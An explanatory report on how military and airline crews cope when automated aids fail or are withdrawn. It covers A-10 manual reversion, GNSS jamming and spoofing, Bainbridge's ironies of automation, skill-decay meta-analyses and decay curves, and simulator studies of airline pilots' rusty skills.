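# When military automation fails: manual reversion, skill decay and the testing of degraded modes

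## What happens when a crew loses an automated aid

Military crews do much of their work with automated aids, which are systems that do part of a task for them, such as an autopilot, a satellite receiver that works out a position, or a language model that drafts an order. An AI aid is an automated aid that relies on machine learning. Armed forces buy automated aids because they usually work faster or more accurately than people. But an aid can break, an enemy can jam or deceive it, and its supplier can withdraw it. The crew must then do the task by hand or with simpler equipment, a change called manual reversion. People in aviation have long asked whether crews can still do this after months or years of relying on an aid, and the question has more recently arisen for staffs that plan with AI.

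### Flying an A-10 without hydraulics

In aircraft, "manual reversion" has a literal meaning. The A-10 Thunderbolt II is an American jet that attacks ground targets from low altitude, within reach of guns and missiles. When the pilot moves the stick, hydraulic actuators normally move the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. The actuators absorb the force of the air, so the feel of the stick is artificial. The aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each with a pump on a different engine, and either can power most of the controls alone.

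If both fail, the pilot selects manual reversion, and cables and pulleys take over. To roll the aircraft, the pilot now uses the stick to move small tabs on the trailing edges of the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll). Air pushing on the tabs swings the ailerons, and the pilot feels those air loads through the stick. One A-10 pilot told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that it was as if the stick had stuck in "quick-setting cement".

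The A-10's manual reversion system was designed to get a damaged aircraft to a safe landing, or at least to friendly territory where the pilot could eject, according to *Manual Reversion Flight Control System for A-10 Aircraft* (Gray, 1982), a study for the US Air Force. As early as 1973, testers had reported an "unacceptable pilot workload" when landing in this mode.

On 7 April 2003, a missile hit the back of Captain Kim Campbell's A-10 over Baghdad, and the jet rolled left and pointed at the city. Haag reported for the Air Force at the time, in *Pilot brings battle-damaged A-10 home safely*, that the whole caution panel lit up and she tried several procedures without success. Then she selected manual reversion, and the jet began to climb. In an interview for Hush-Kit, *Flying & Fighting in the A-10 Thunderbolt II* (2021), Campbell recalled that both hydraulic gauges read zero and that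 the 300 miles back to base were a struggle. Her flight lead inspected the damage from his own aircraft and talked her through the checklists, because flying took all her attention.

Campbell had flown in manual reversion once, during initial training, and had never practised landing in it. The checklist allowed a landing attempt only in ideal conditions, and the recommended course was to eject. With the wind straight down the runway, her jet flying well and an hour to think, she chose to land.

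On a normal approach, an A-10 pilot reduces power just before touchdown. In manual reversion, reducing power drops the nose, and a pilot who did so in the 1991 Gulf War was killed. Campbell knew how that pilot had died, so she kept the power on and landed safely. Her habits from hundreds of ordinary landings would have endangered her at that moment. Reversion can be a different job from normal flying, rather than the same job with less help.

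Campbell's A-10 was in a degraded mode, in which a system still works but some functions are lost or unreliable. She had a fallback mode, the planned way of doing the task once the aid is lost. A fallback mode consists of equipment, a procedure and skills. The A-10 had the cables and the checklist, but the Air Force had done almost nothing to ensure that pilots had the skill. Campbell later recommended that all pilots practise the landing in simulators.

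Landing is not always the right choice. When enemy fire hit an A-10 over Iran in April 2026, its pilot flew to another country, judged that the aircraft could not land and ejected over friendly territory (Schogol and White, 2026, *General confirms A-10 lost, helicopter damaged during F-15 rescue in Iran*). The Air Force is now retiring the A-10, and *Davis-Monthan AFB Inactivates its Last A-10C Thunderbolt II Units* (Satam, 2026) describes one step in that process.

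### Stopped, wrong or withdrawn

Campbell's hydraulics failed in a way she could not have missed. Aids can also keep running but give wrong output, or someone can withdraw them, and each of these losses puts different demands on a crew.

Satellite navigation shows the difference between an aid that visibly stops working and one that gives wrong output. GPS is the American satellite navigation system, and GNSS is the general name for all such systems. ACI, the association of the world's airports, has noted that people who deal with GPS disruptions share no common vocabulary, so this report defines two terms. Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts, so that it reports a wrong position or time.

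Jamming usually makes an aid stop working in a way the crew can notice. Aircraft electronics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. A breakdown is often just as obvious. Spoofing and corrupted data, such as a map file with a hill in the wrong place, instead cause the aid to give wrong output.

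Withdrawal can happen without any fault in the aid, such as when a headquarters loses its network link or a government falls out with a supplier. The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is one example. The loss is obvious, but it can last for months and affect every unit at once. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) similarly asks for soldiers who can fight when AI systems are "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient".

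The loss of an aid is hardest to notice when the aid keeps working but gives wrong output. A navigation receiver can raise an alarm when it loses its signal, but if it accepts a false signal, known as spoofing, it detects no fault to report and the display looks much as it did a minute earlier. According to a 2024 meeting paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the effects of spoofing can be subtle and may escape the crew at first. Some attackers jam the receiver before spoofing it, destroying the recent data it would have used to recognise an impossible jump in position.

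To catch the error, the crew needs a second source that does not depend on the first, such as a landmark or a radio beacon on the ground. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil flying, stresses such cross-checks in its revised guide for pilots. But fewer sources are independent than it may seem. The FAA's *GPS Interference* explains that communication, surveillance and safety functions may all need a valid satellite signal. Instruments that share one false signal can show matching readings that are all wrong. Pilots also learn to trust their instruments, which are usually right. The false readings can persist after the spoofing ends, so even a crew that has caught the deception may not know when to trust the receiver again.

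### From noticing to doing

After any kind of loss, the crew has to notice the failure, decide to stop using the aid, take over in time, and do the task unaided. Over Baghdad, the pilot noticed the failure easily, decided to stop using the aid after a few procedures failed, and had to take over before the jet hit the ground. The pilot then flew unaided for an hour. A ship's crew with a spoofed receiver might have hours to take over and still run aground because nobody doubted the position on the screen.

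Deciding to stop using an aid is a separate step from noticing a problem, because people can suspect an aid is faulty and keep using it. They can also abandon an aid that is working. The FAA's guide, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, lists mistrust of flight-deck systems and late or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference on pilots. A pilot who has heard several false alarms has reason to doubt the next one, which may be real.

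The crew must complete all four steps, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew completes each step nine times in ten, given that it completed the one before. Its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so it fails about one time in three. When a researcher tells participants that the aid is off, they no longer have to notice or decide, so a good result shows only that they could complete the remaining steps.

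Researchers most often want to know return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task immediately after losing an aid they have been using. This figure means little on its own. If a crew that has lost GPS misses its destination by 200 metres, the crew may be out of practice, or 200 metres may be as close as anyone gets with a map and compass. To tell which, researchers need an unaided baseline, the measured performance of comparable crews who do the task without the aid.

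An engineering test by the developers can show that an A-10's cables move its tabs. Finding out whether ordinary squadron pilots can land the aircraft requires an operational test, in which the intended users work under realistic conditions.

### Why people do badly without the aid

A crew that performs a task badly without its automated aid may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but have lost track of the situation. The usual diagnosis is lost skill, but all three causes look the same to an observer. Skill decay (also "skill atrophy" or "skill fade") is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. Researchers study it by varying the retention interval, the time between the last practice and the test.

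A-10 pilots had barely learned to fly in manual reversion in the first place. In the early 1980s, Gray tested twelve of them in a simulator. All were combat-ready and had some experience of manual reversion in the air, and they averaged 450 hours in the A-10. Each flew 24 short missions. In half of the missions, one engine and one hydraulic system failed. In the other half, both hydraulic systems failed, which forced the pilot into manual reversion. The failure came during a climbing turn, a steep turn or the approach to land.

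The twelve qualified pilots averaged 0.83 crashes each over their first six missions in manual reversion, or about ten crashes in total. Over their last six missions the average was 0.08, a single crash. Gray ran no statistical test on the crashes, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator. That cannot explain most of it, because the same pilots never crashed in the same simulator with the simpler failure. They had lacked practice, and two days of it made a large difference.

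Operators can also lose track of the situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that someone who controls a process by hand keeps a current mental picture of what it is doing, what it will do next and what to do about that. She called this working storage. It takes time to build, and operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system does not have it when the alarm sounds.

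The three causes need different remedies. Decayed skills need refresher practice, and skills that someone never learned need proper instruction. Neither helps much if a navigator can plot a position well but has not followed the ship's progress for two hours. That navigator needs a few minutes to catch up, or better displays. One way to tell the cases apart is to allow those minutes and see whether performance recovers.

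### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's larger point was that automation tends to produce all three causes together. She wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck, but her reasoning applies to any crew that uses an automated aid.

Designers automate the tasks they can fully specify and leave people with the ones that nobody could think how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the system and take over when it fails, which requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Without use, that skill deteriorates, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. As a result, Bainbridge writes, a "formerly experienced operator" may "now be an inexperienced one".

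Knowledge also fades when people stop running a process by hand, because they easily recall what they use often and learn how the process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which a spoofed receiver does not do.

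When an operator has to take over, something has already gone wrong, so the situation probably calls for unusual actions. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper contains no experiment of its own, and its strength is in how it combines other people's findings. It has still been very influential. In a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016. Strauch also pointed to an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

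Some of the findings Bainbridge cited suggest that an aid can help a crew keep track of the situation as well as make it lose track. In one, pilots in an aircraft emergency reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Her argument also depends on a lack of practice, so it no longer holds for a crew that follows her suggestion of a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical.

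Several observations would show her to be wrong. The claim that skill fades would be false if people who had relied on an aid for years without practising matched the unaided baseline as soon as they lost it. The claim about monitoring would be false if monitors caught failures as quickly and as often as people doing the task by hand. She would also be wrong if most takeovers were routine enough for a rusty skill to suffice. And if crews with very reliable aids took over as well as crews whose aids often failed, with the same amount of training, there would be no reason to spend more on training the first group.

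A fall in accidents after automation would not refute Bainbridge's claim that crews lose skills they stop using, because an aid can prevent many ordinary errors and still leave its crew worse at handling a rare emergency. The simulator crashes in the A-10 do not support her claim either, since those pilots had never had much of the skill to lose. The results can also differ between skills. Bainbridge expected fine manual control to suffer, but *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that the airline pilots tested could mostly still fly by hand and had more trouble keeping track of where they were.

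## Experiments on how fast unused skills decay

Bainbridge argued that operators lose manual skills they stop using, but she did not say how quickly. The speed determines how often they need refresher training. An annual refresher is enough for a navigator whose plotting skill lasts two years, but a navigator who loses most of that skill in two months would be out of practice for most of the year. Psychologists have measured the loss since the early 1900s, nearly always with the same basic design. They train people to a set standard (the criterion), keep them away from the task for a while, and then test them again.

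The first experimenters used themselves as subjects. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes a psychologist named Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, learned to type over five months and repeated the test after 25 years and again after 50, when aged over 80. People in these early studies typically could not resume at their previous level, but they regained it with less practice than they had first needed.

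A retention experiment gives two results. The first is the loss, which is the gap between the last score in training and the first score after the break. The second is the amount of practice needed to relearn the skill. If a sailor needed 20 attempts to learn a task and needs five to recover it (invented numbers), relearning takes a quarter of the original training. A crew that fumbles the first attempt but is fine by the fourth can look bad on the first result and good on the second. Fumbling the first attempt is a minor nuisance on a training range, but Campbell had only one chance to land her damaged A-10. The first attempt matters most for a fallback mode, and many experiments obscure it by averaging several attempts at the retest.

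### What the pooled experiments found

The best-known summary of this research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and three colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. To compare losses in skills such as typing and tracking a moving target, they expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Someone in the middle of a newly trained group who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of that group.

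Tatel later repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period, but included only motor skills, which involve moving the body or handling something. This excluded tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The table shows the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results for each average in brackets. The right-hand column covers only tests scored for accuracy.

| Time without practice | 1998 meta-analysis, all skills | Tatel, motor skills only |
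|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | none (3) | counted in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Longer gaps went with larger losses in the 1998 data, with a correlation of about 0.5, but the rows do not form a smooth curve. In the middle column, the loss after two weeks is more than twice the loss after two months, which cannot be how people forget. Each row mixes different tasks, and some rows rest on very few results. Half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. The motor-skill column is more useful for crews who steer, aim or fly. It suggests they would lose little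 in the first week and a great deal after a year, though the figure for more than a year comes from only seven results.

In the 1998 study, performance fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (by an average of 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by 0.33, so a crew that is out of practice may work at nearly its old pace but make more mistakes.

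Researchers disagree about whether people retain fixed procedures or continuous control better. A fixed procedure has a set order of steps and a clear end, like stripping a rifle, whereas continuous control requires constant adjustment, like holding a gunsight on a moving target. Reviews from the 1960s to the 1980s concluded that people retain continuous control better. Arthur's team found the opposite, with losses of 1.04 for continuous tasks and 0.71 for fixed ones, but suspected that this was a statistical accident, because most of the continuous tasks in their collection were also cognitive. A 2013 meta-analysis of workplace training by Wang and colleagues found that people retained continuous tasks slightly better. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell at the same rate for both kinds of task. The distinction may be too crude for real work, since an instrument approach involves both.

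Overlearning is practice that continues after a trainee has reached the required standard, as when armies make recruits strip a weapon over and over. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that it improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations across a mix of factual and practical tasks. The 1998 study found little effect, but 87% of its sources did not report enough detail to work out how much overlearning had taken place, so its result is weak evidence against overlearning.

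Tatel then extended the work to newer studies, many of them from medicine. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on motor skills. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

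These averages combine very different tasks. In the dissertation, accuracy fell by 0.16 standard deviations a month on artificial laboratory tasks, but by only about 0.05 on real-world tasks. Skill at complex tasks tended to last better than skill at simple ones. Even infrequent chances to perform during the gap, some of them no more than an earlier retest, slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, most of the average rate. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy, and 5% in speed. The number of months a crew has gone without practice is therefore a rather poor guide to how well it will do unless one also knows the task and the training.

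The averages may also understate how much skill people lose. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, so the retest may have served as more training, but 122 were longer. Tatel suspects that many participants relearned the task during the retest, or practised in the meantime without the researchers reporting it. Others may have slowed down to be more careful, which could have improved their accuracy and hidden a loss of skill.

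### Six months away from the stick

In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) followed the same people through learning, forgetting and relearning, which pooled results cannot do. The 38 participants at Delft University of Technology, nearly all of them students, had never tried this kind of tracking task. The researchers chose novices because they could not ask working pilots to stop flying for half a year.

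Each participant sat in a simulator with a sidestick and a display like an artificial horizon. The computer kept changing the target roll and pitch, in a pattern too irregular to learn, and the participant tried to match them. The simulated aircraft was a medium-sized airliner close to a stall, which made it slightly unstable. Training took 100 runs of 90 seconds, spread over four days, and the display showed the score after each run.

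The researchers then split the participants into three groups of 12 or 13 with similar results. One group came back only after six months, another at three and six months, and the last at two, four and six months. Visits before the final one were kept to five runs each to limit how much people could relearn.

By the end of training, the typical error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 degrees in roll. When the groups first returned, their errors had grown by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll. Every group's decline was statistically significant but modest. Roll errors had started at around 6.4 degrees, so participants had lost roughly an eighth of their improvement in roll.

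Wijlens and colleagues found that the groups had lost about the same amount of skill whether they first returned after two, three or six months. They had expected skill to hold up at first and then fall faster and faster, as two earlier flying experiments had found, but concluded that it probably drops quickly in the first months and then levels off. They inferred this from four points in time, and fitted curves to the learning and relearning but not to the decay. With a dozen people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference between three months and six. In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, a thesis on the same experiment, Wijlens (2019) says that an accurate decay curve would need more people and gaps ranging from a few hours to several years.

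The evidence on relearning is firmer. The researchers described learning with this formula:

error on run *i* = *p*ₐ + (1 − *F*)ⁱ × (*p*₀ − *p*ₐ)

Here *p*₀ is the error at the start, *p*ₐ is the level at which the error settles, and *F* is the share of the remaining excess that each run removes. For the group with the full six-month break, *F* in pitch was 0.065 during training and 0.226 at the retest, so halving the excess error took about ten runs in training and fewer than three at the retest. In roll, the number of runs fell from about 15 to fewer than ten. After 25 runs, less than 40 minutes of flying, no group's average error differed significantly from its level at the end of training.

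The experiment was also meant to find the best interval between refreshers, but the results are unclear. Five runs were enough to restore the group that returned after two months, but not the group that returned after three, which hints that short, frequent sessions work better. Yet the group with the three-month session did worst at six months, behind people who had not practised at all, though the difference was not statistically significant and may be chance. Individuals also varied a lot. One participant was still clearly worse after all 25 runs, while a few ended up slightly better than at the end of training. A force that needs every crew to cope would care more about that one participant than about the group average.

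The results fit the idea that overlearning protects a skill. Participants mastered pitch sooner than roll, so more of their 100 runs in pitch counted as overlearning, and their pitch skill declined less. However, roll errors were also harder to see on the display, and the experiment did not vary the amount of practice between participants, which would have tested the idea properly.

### Predicting decay in military tasks

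An army has too many tasks to run a six-month experiment on each. In the 1980s the US Army Research Institute, which studies training and personnel, looked for a way to predict forgetting from the features of a task. Its researchers classified tasks by the kind of thinking they require, according to *Measuring Learning Transfer*, a study by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. This work led to the User's Decision Aid. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention*, by Rose, Radtke and colleagues, gives instructions for people who schedule training, from squad to battalion level, with one version for pencil and paper and one for a computer.

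The trainer answers ten questions about a task, such as whether soldiers may use a checklist, how many steps the task has and whether their order matters, whether each step shows the soldier that it was done correctly, and how many facts a soldier must remember. Each answer earns points, and the trainer looks up the total in a table to find the share of soldiers who should still be able to do the task after a given number of months. The method predicts results for a unit but cannot identify which soldiers will fail.

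Under this scoring, a good checklist raises the predicted retention of a fallback task without any extra training. The method also predicts worse retention for tasks with many steps, whereas Tatel later found that tasks with more distinct steps were retained slightly better. However, Tatel's simple tasks were mostly artificial laboratory ones, so the difference may be due more to the laboratory setting than to the number of steps.

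During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army recalled reservists who had left active service and had not trained since, which let the institute study forgetting on a large scale. Wisher and colleagues tested how much the reservists still knew and could do. Knowledge of the job had faded sooner than the ability to shoot, which matches the split between cognitive and physical tasks in the 1998 meta-analysis. Unlike most retention experiments, this study tested real soldiers with real training. But the soldiers had not left the service at randomly assigned times, so those who had been out longest may have differed in other ways.

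Soldiers do not always relearn as quickly as the Delft students did. Tatel cites work by Henik and colleagues (1999) on tank crews, who forgot the procedures for the gunner's position and the missile launcher when they did not practise them. Simple refresher exercises often failed to restore this knowledge.

Few experiments cover the kind of work a headquarters does. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) tested something close to it in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, a study for the US Air Force. They paid 192 people to train for about 17 hours on a simulation of modern naval warfare, in which the player commands a carrier group and decides where to send its ships and aircraft. Everyone then stopped training for eight weeks. People who had spread their training out retained more than those who had packed it together. Some participants watched video clips of good and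 bad play during the break, which helped them adapt to new situations afterwards. Tests of ability and motivation poorly predicted who would do well, so a commander could not rely on them to pick the right people in advance.

### When to schedule the refresher

A commander cannot work out from a loss in standard deviations alone how many crews would still pass a test. A fairly ordinary decline can push a large share of people below the pass mark. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had qualified in those skills. To set a refresher date, a trainer needs a pass mark and a curve that predicts when the crew will fall below it.

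Researchers usually model skill decay with an exponential curve or a power law. In both formulas below, *R*₀ is the success rate at the end of training and *t* is the time since then, in months.

Exponential: *R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × e^(−λ*t*)

Power law: *R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × (1 + *t*)^(−*b*)

On the exponential curve, a crew loses the same fraction of its remaining skill every month, and λ sets that fraction. On the power law, skill declines steeply at first and then very slowly, because the crew loses the same fraction each time 1 + *t* doubles. It loses the same fraction between months one and three, for example, as between months three and seven.

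In an invented example, a crew fixes its position correctly by hand in 95% of attempts on the day its training ends, and in 90% a month later. These figures give λ = ln(95/90) ≈ 0.054 and *b* = ln(95/90)/ln 2 ≈ 0.078. The commander wants a refresher before success drops below 80%. Success reaches that level after ln(95/80)/0.054, or about 3.2 months, on the exponential curve and after about eight months on the power law. After a year without practice, the exponential curve predicts 50% success and the power law 78%.

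The power law can also allow less time than the exponential curve when the first retest comes late. Suppose the crew is first retested after a year and succeeds 70% of the time (also an invented figure). The exponential curve then crosses 80% after nearly seven months, but the power law crosses it after only 3.2 because it puts most of the year's loss into the first few months. Even when both curves are fitted to the same retest, they give different estimates for the months before and after it. Testing crews both early and late would narrow the range of estimates.

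DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a report by Australia's defence research organisation, likewise found that how a training model represents retention greatly affects its results. The choice of curve also affects published advice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) uses the exponential curve to work out how often airline pilots should practise to keep at least 80% of their original skill. For the mental side of manual flying, it assumes a loss of about 30% over four months, an estimate from earlier research. The exponential curve then falls to 80% after two and a half months, while a power law through the same two points does so after about seven weeks.

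The experiments do not settle which curve is right. The Delft results suggest a decline that levels off, as in the power law. A straight line fits Tatel's pooled data about as well as any other curve, but each of the pooled studies tested different people on a different task. Averages can also mislead. If every member of a group forgets exponentially but at different rates, the group's average will level off because the fast forgetters have little left to lose. The power law and the exponential also both eventually fall to zero, whereas a crew with no training might still succeed occasionally.

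The US Air Force Research Laboratory has used a more detailed model called the Predictive Performance Equation. It treats the strength of a skill, *M*, as the product of how much a person has practised and how long ago:

*M* = *N*ᶜ × *T*^(−*d*)

*N* is the number of practice sessions so far, and the exponent *c* is small, so each extra session adds less than the one before. *T* is an average of the time since each session, with recent sessions counting for more. This part is a power law, and *d* sets how quickly the skill decays. The model makes *d* smaller when the sessions were far apart, which is how it captures the advantage of spreading training out. A second formula turns strength into a predicted success rate:

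success = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − *M*)/*s*))

The predicted chance of success is 50% when *M* equals the threshold τ, and *s* sets how sharply it rises as *M* increases. The user fits the model to a person's or crew's past scores, then uses it to predict when their chance of success will fall too low. Two crews with the same training can therefore have different refresher dates.

That makes the equation more useful than a single curve for everybody, provided there are scores to fit. These scores come from regular training by hand, so a crew that has used an automated aid for every task since qualifying produces none, even though its refresher date most needs predicting.

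### Crews with an aid have not stopped working

Nearly everyone in these experiments stopped doing the task altogether. The Delft students had no reason to track a simulated horizon between visits. But a ship's navigator who uses GPS still plans routes, watches the depth and compares the chart with the coast. The navigator has given up only some of the work of fixing a position. If that counts as occasional practice, the navigator should lose skill more slowly than the averages suggest.

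The navigator could also do worse than someone who has been idle. Tatel describes two long-standing explanations for why people lose skills. The memory of the right movements may fade without use, or things people learn in the meantime may interfere with it. If fading is the only cause, a crew that works with an aid should do no worse than a crew that has done nothing. But if new learning interferes, every day with the aid strengthens habits that may be wrong without it. For example, an A-10 pilot's habit of reducing power before touchdown is dangerous in manual reversion, and it would presumably be weaker in a pilot who had not flown for six months.

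An experiment could test whether using an automated aid erodes manual skill more than disuse alone does. Everyone would train by hand, and then for six months one group would do nothing, a second would use the aid and a third would continue by hand. All three would then take the same manual test. If the group with the aid did worse than the idle group, the likely reason would be that using the aid had interfered with the manual skill. The usual retention experiment includes only the idle group.

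The participants' experience matters too. The Delft students had two and a half hours of practice before their break, whereas an experienced crew may have thousands. If overlearning works as its supporters believe, long practice should protect a skill, which may be why Casner's airline pilots could mostly still fly by hand. But many younger crews will have learned with the aid from the start, and may never have reached the standard that retention experiments require before the break begins.

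## Experiments that take automation away from people who rely on it

Switching off an aid that people have relied on for years is a more direct test than a retention experiment. Researchers have mostly done this with airline pilots, who use automation on nearly every flight and can make dangerous mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone.

### Sixteen airline pilots in a 747 simulator

In the best-known of these experiments, Casner and colleagues found that pilots were better at flying by hand than at keeping track of where they were. They tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 career flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. All had practised flying by basic instruments at length in their early training. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to stay in practice.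 Only two also switched off the flight director, which shows the pilot how to move the controls to stay on the route.

In a simulator of the same aircraft, the pilots followed a stored route with three levels of automation. With full automation, the autopilot moved the controls and the autothrottle set the engine power. With the flight director, the pilot moved the controls by following its cues, and the autothrottle set the power. With "raw data", the pilot flew using the basic instruments, without the autopilot or flight director. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. To save time, pilots used full automation only on the arrival.

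The table shows how many assigned courses, speeds and altitudes the pilots missed. A miss was an error of more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or a course error that moved the needle to the end of its scale.

| Assignment | Full automation | Flight director | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
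| Approach: sideways guidance | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: vertical guidance | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

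In total, the pilots missed 34 of 336 assignments on raw data and 19 of 336 with the flight director. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the levels of help on the arrival or the approach. They concluded that the pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were rusty but largely intact. But with only 16 pilots, they could easily have missed a real difference.

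On the arrival, pilots missed more speeds with the flight director than on raw data. Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with how the autothrottle works without the autopilot, or with pilots' understanding of it. Flying with partial automation can therefore be harder than flying with none, which matters for any crew that falls back on a degraded mode.

The only significant difference was in speed control during the missed approach, and the paper's table and text disagree about which condition was worse. The table lists the 12 misses under raw data, but the text reports more misses with the flight director. If the table is right, pilots without guidance missed more than a third of their target speeds in the busiest phase of the flight, so it would be hard to call their speed control intact.

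The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position, shows it on a map and automatically switches to each new leg. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so nearly all of them still knew how to work the equipment.

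The pilots had trouble keeping track of what came next, and only one made no errors. Four failed to start a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Four did not set the final course to the runway, seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

By error rate, the two kinds of skill were closer than the paper's conclusion suggests. The pilots made 27 errors in 160 navigation tasks, or 17%, and missed 10% of their assignments when flying on raw data. But the navigation errors were much larger, with altitude errors averaging 4,686 feet in the navigation test and 732 feet on the raw-data arrivals.

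The researchers also tested whether pilots could recognise a faulty instrument, after secretly disabling the system that normally reports such faults. They made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the pilot's heading indicator, and blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading in the cockpit, much as ice did before the loss of Air France 447 in 2009. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many went on using the faulty instrument. All five pilots who did not compare the altimeter with another one in the cockpit strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who made the comparison.

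Without a reliable airspeed reading, 15 of the 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others.

About every two minutes in normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their navigation skills by closely following what the automation does, and lose them by letting their attention drift. If so, crews could maintain some skills without switching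 off the automation. But an easily distracted pilot would make more errors during the experiment even without having lost any skill. With so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), John Hansman of MIT called 16 pilots a reasonable number, given the cost of realistic simulator studies. The lack of a baseline is a more serious weakness, because Casner's team had not tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation and had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon every week. Some of the errors may reflect the difficulty of navigating by beacon near an unfamiliar airport rather than lost skill. The experiment also could not measure how fast skills fade, because the researchers tested each pilot only once. Leonidov cites it as the source of the 30% loss over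 four months, but the researchers reported no such figure.

### Hand-flying depends on recent practice

Other simulator studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. The pilots flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a shifting crosswind, followed by a missed approach. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak, although all had just passed their annual licence check. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) later published the work as *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*.

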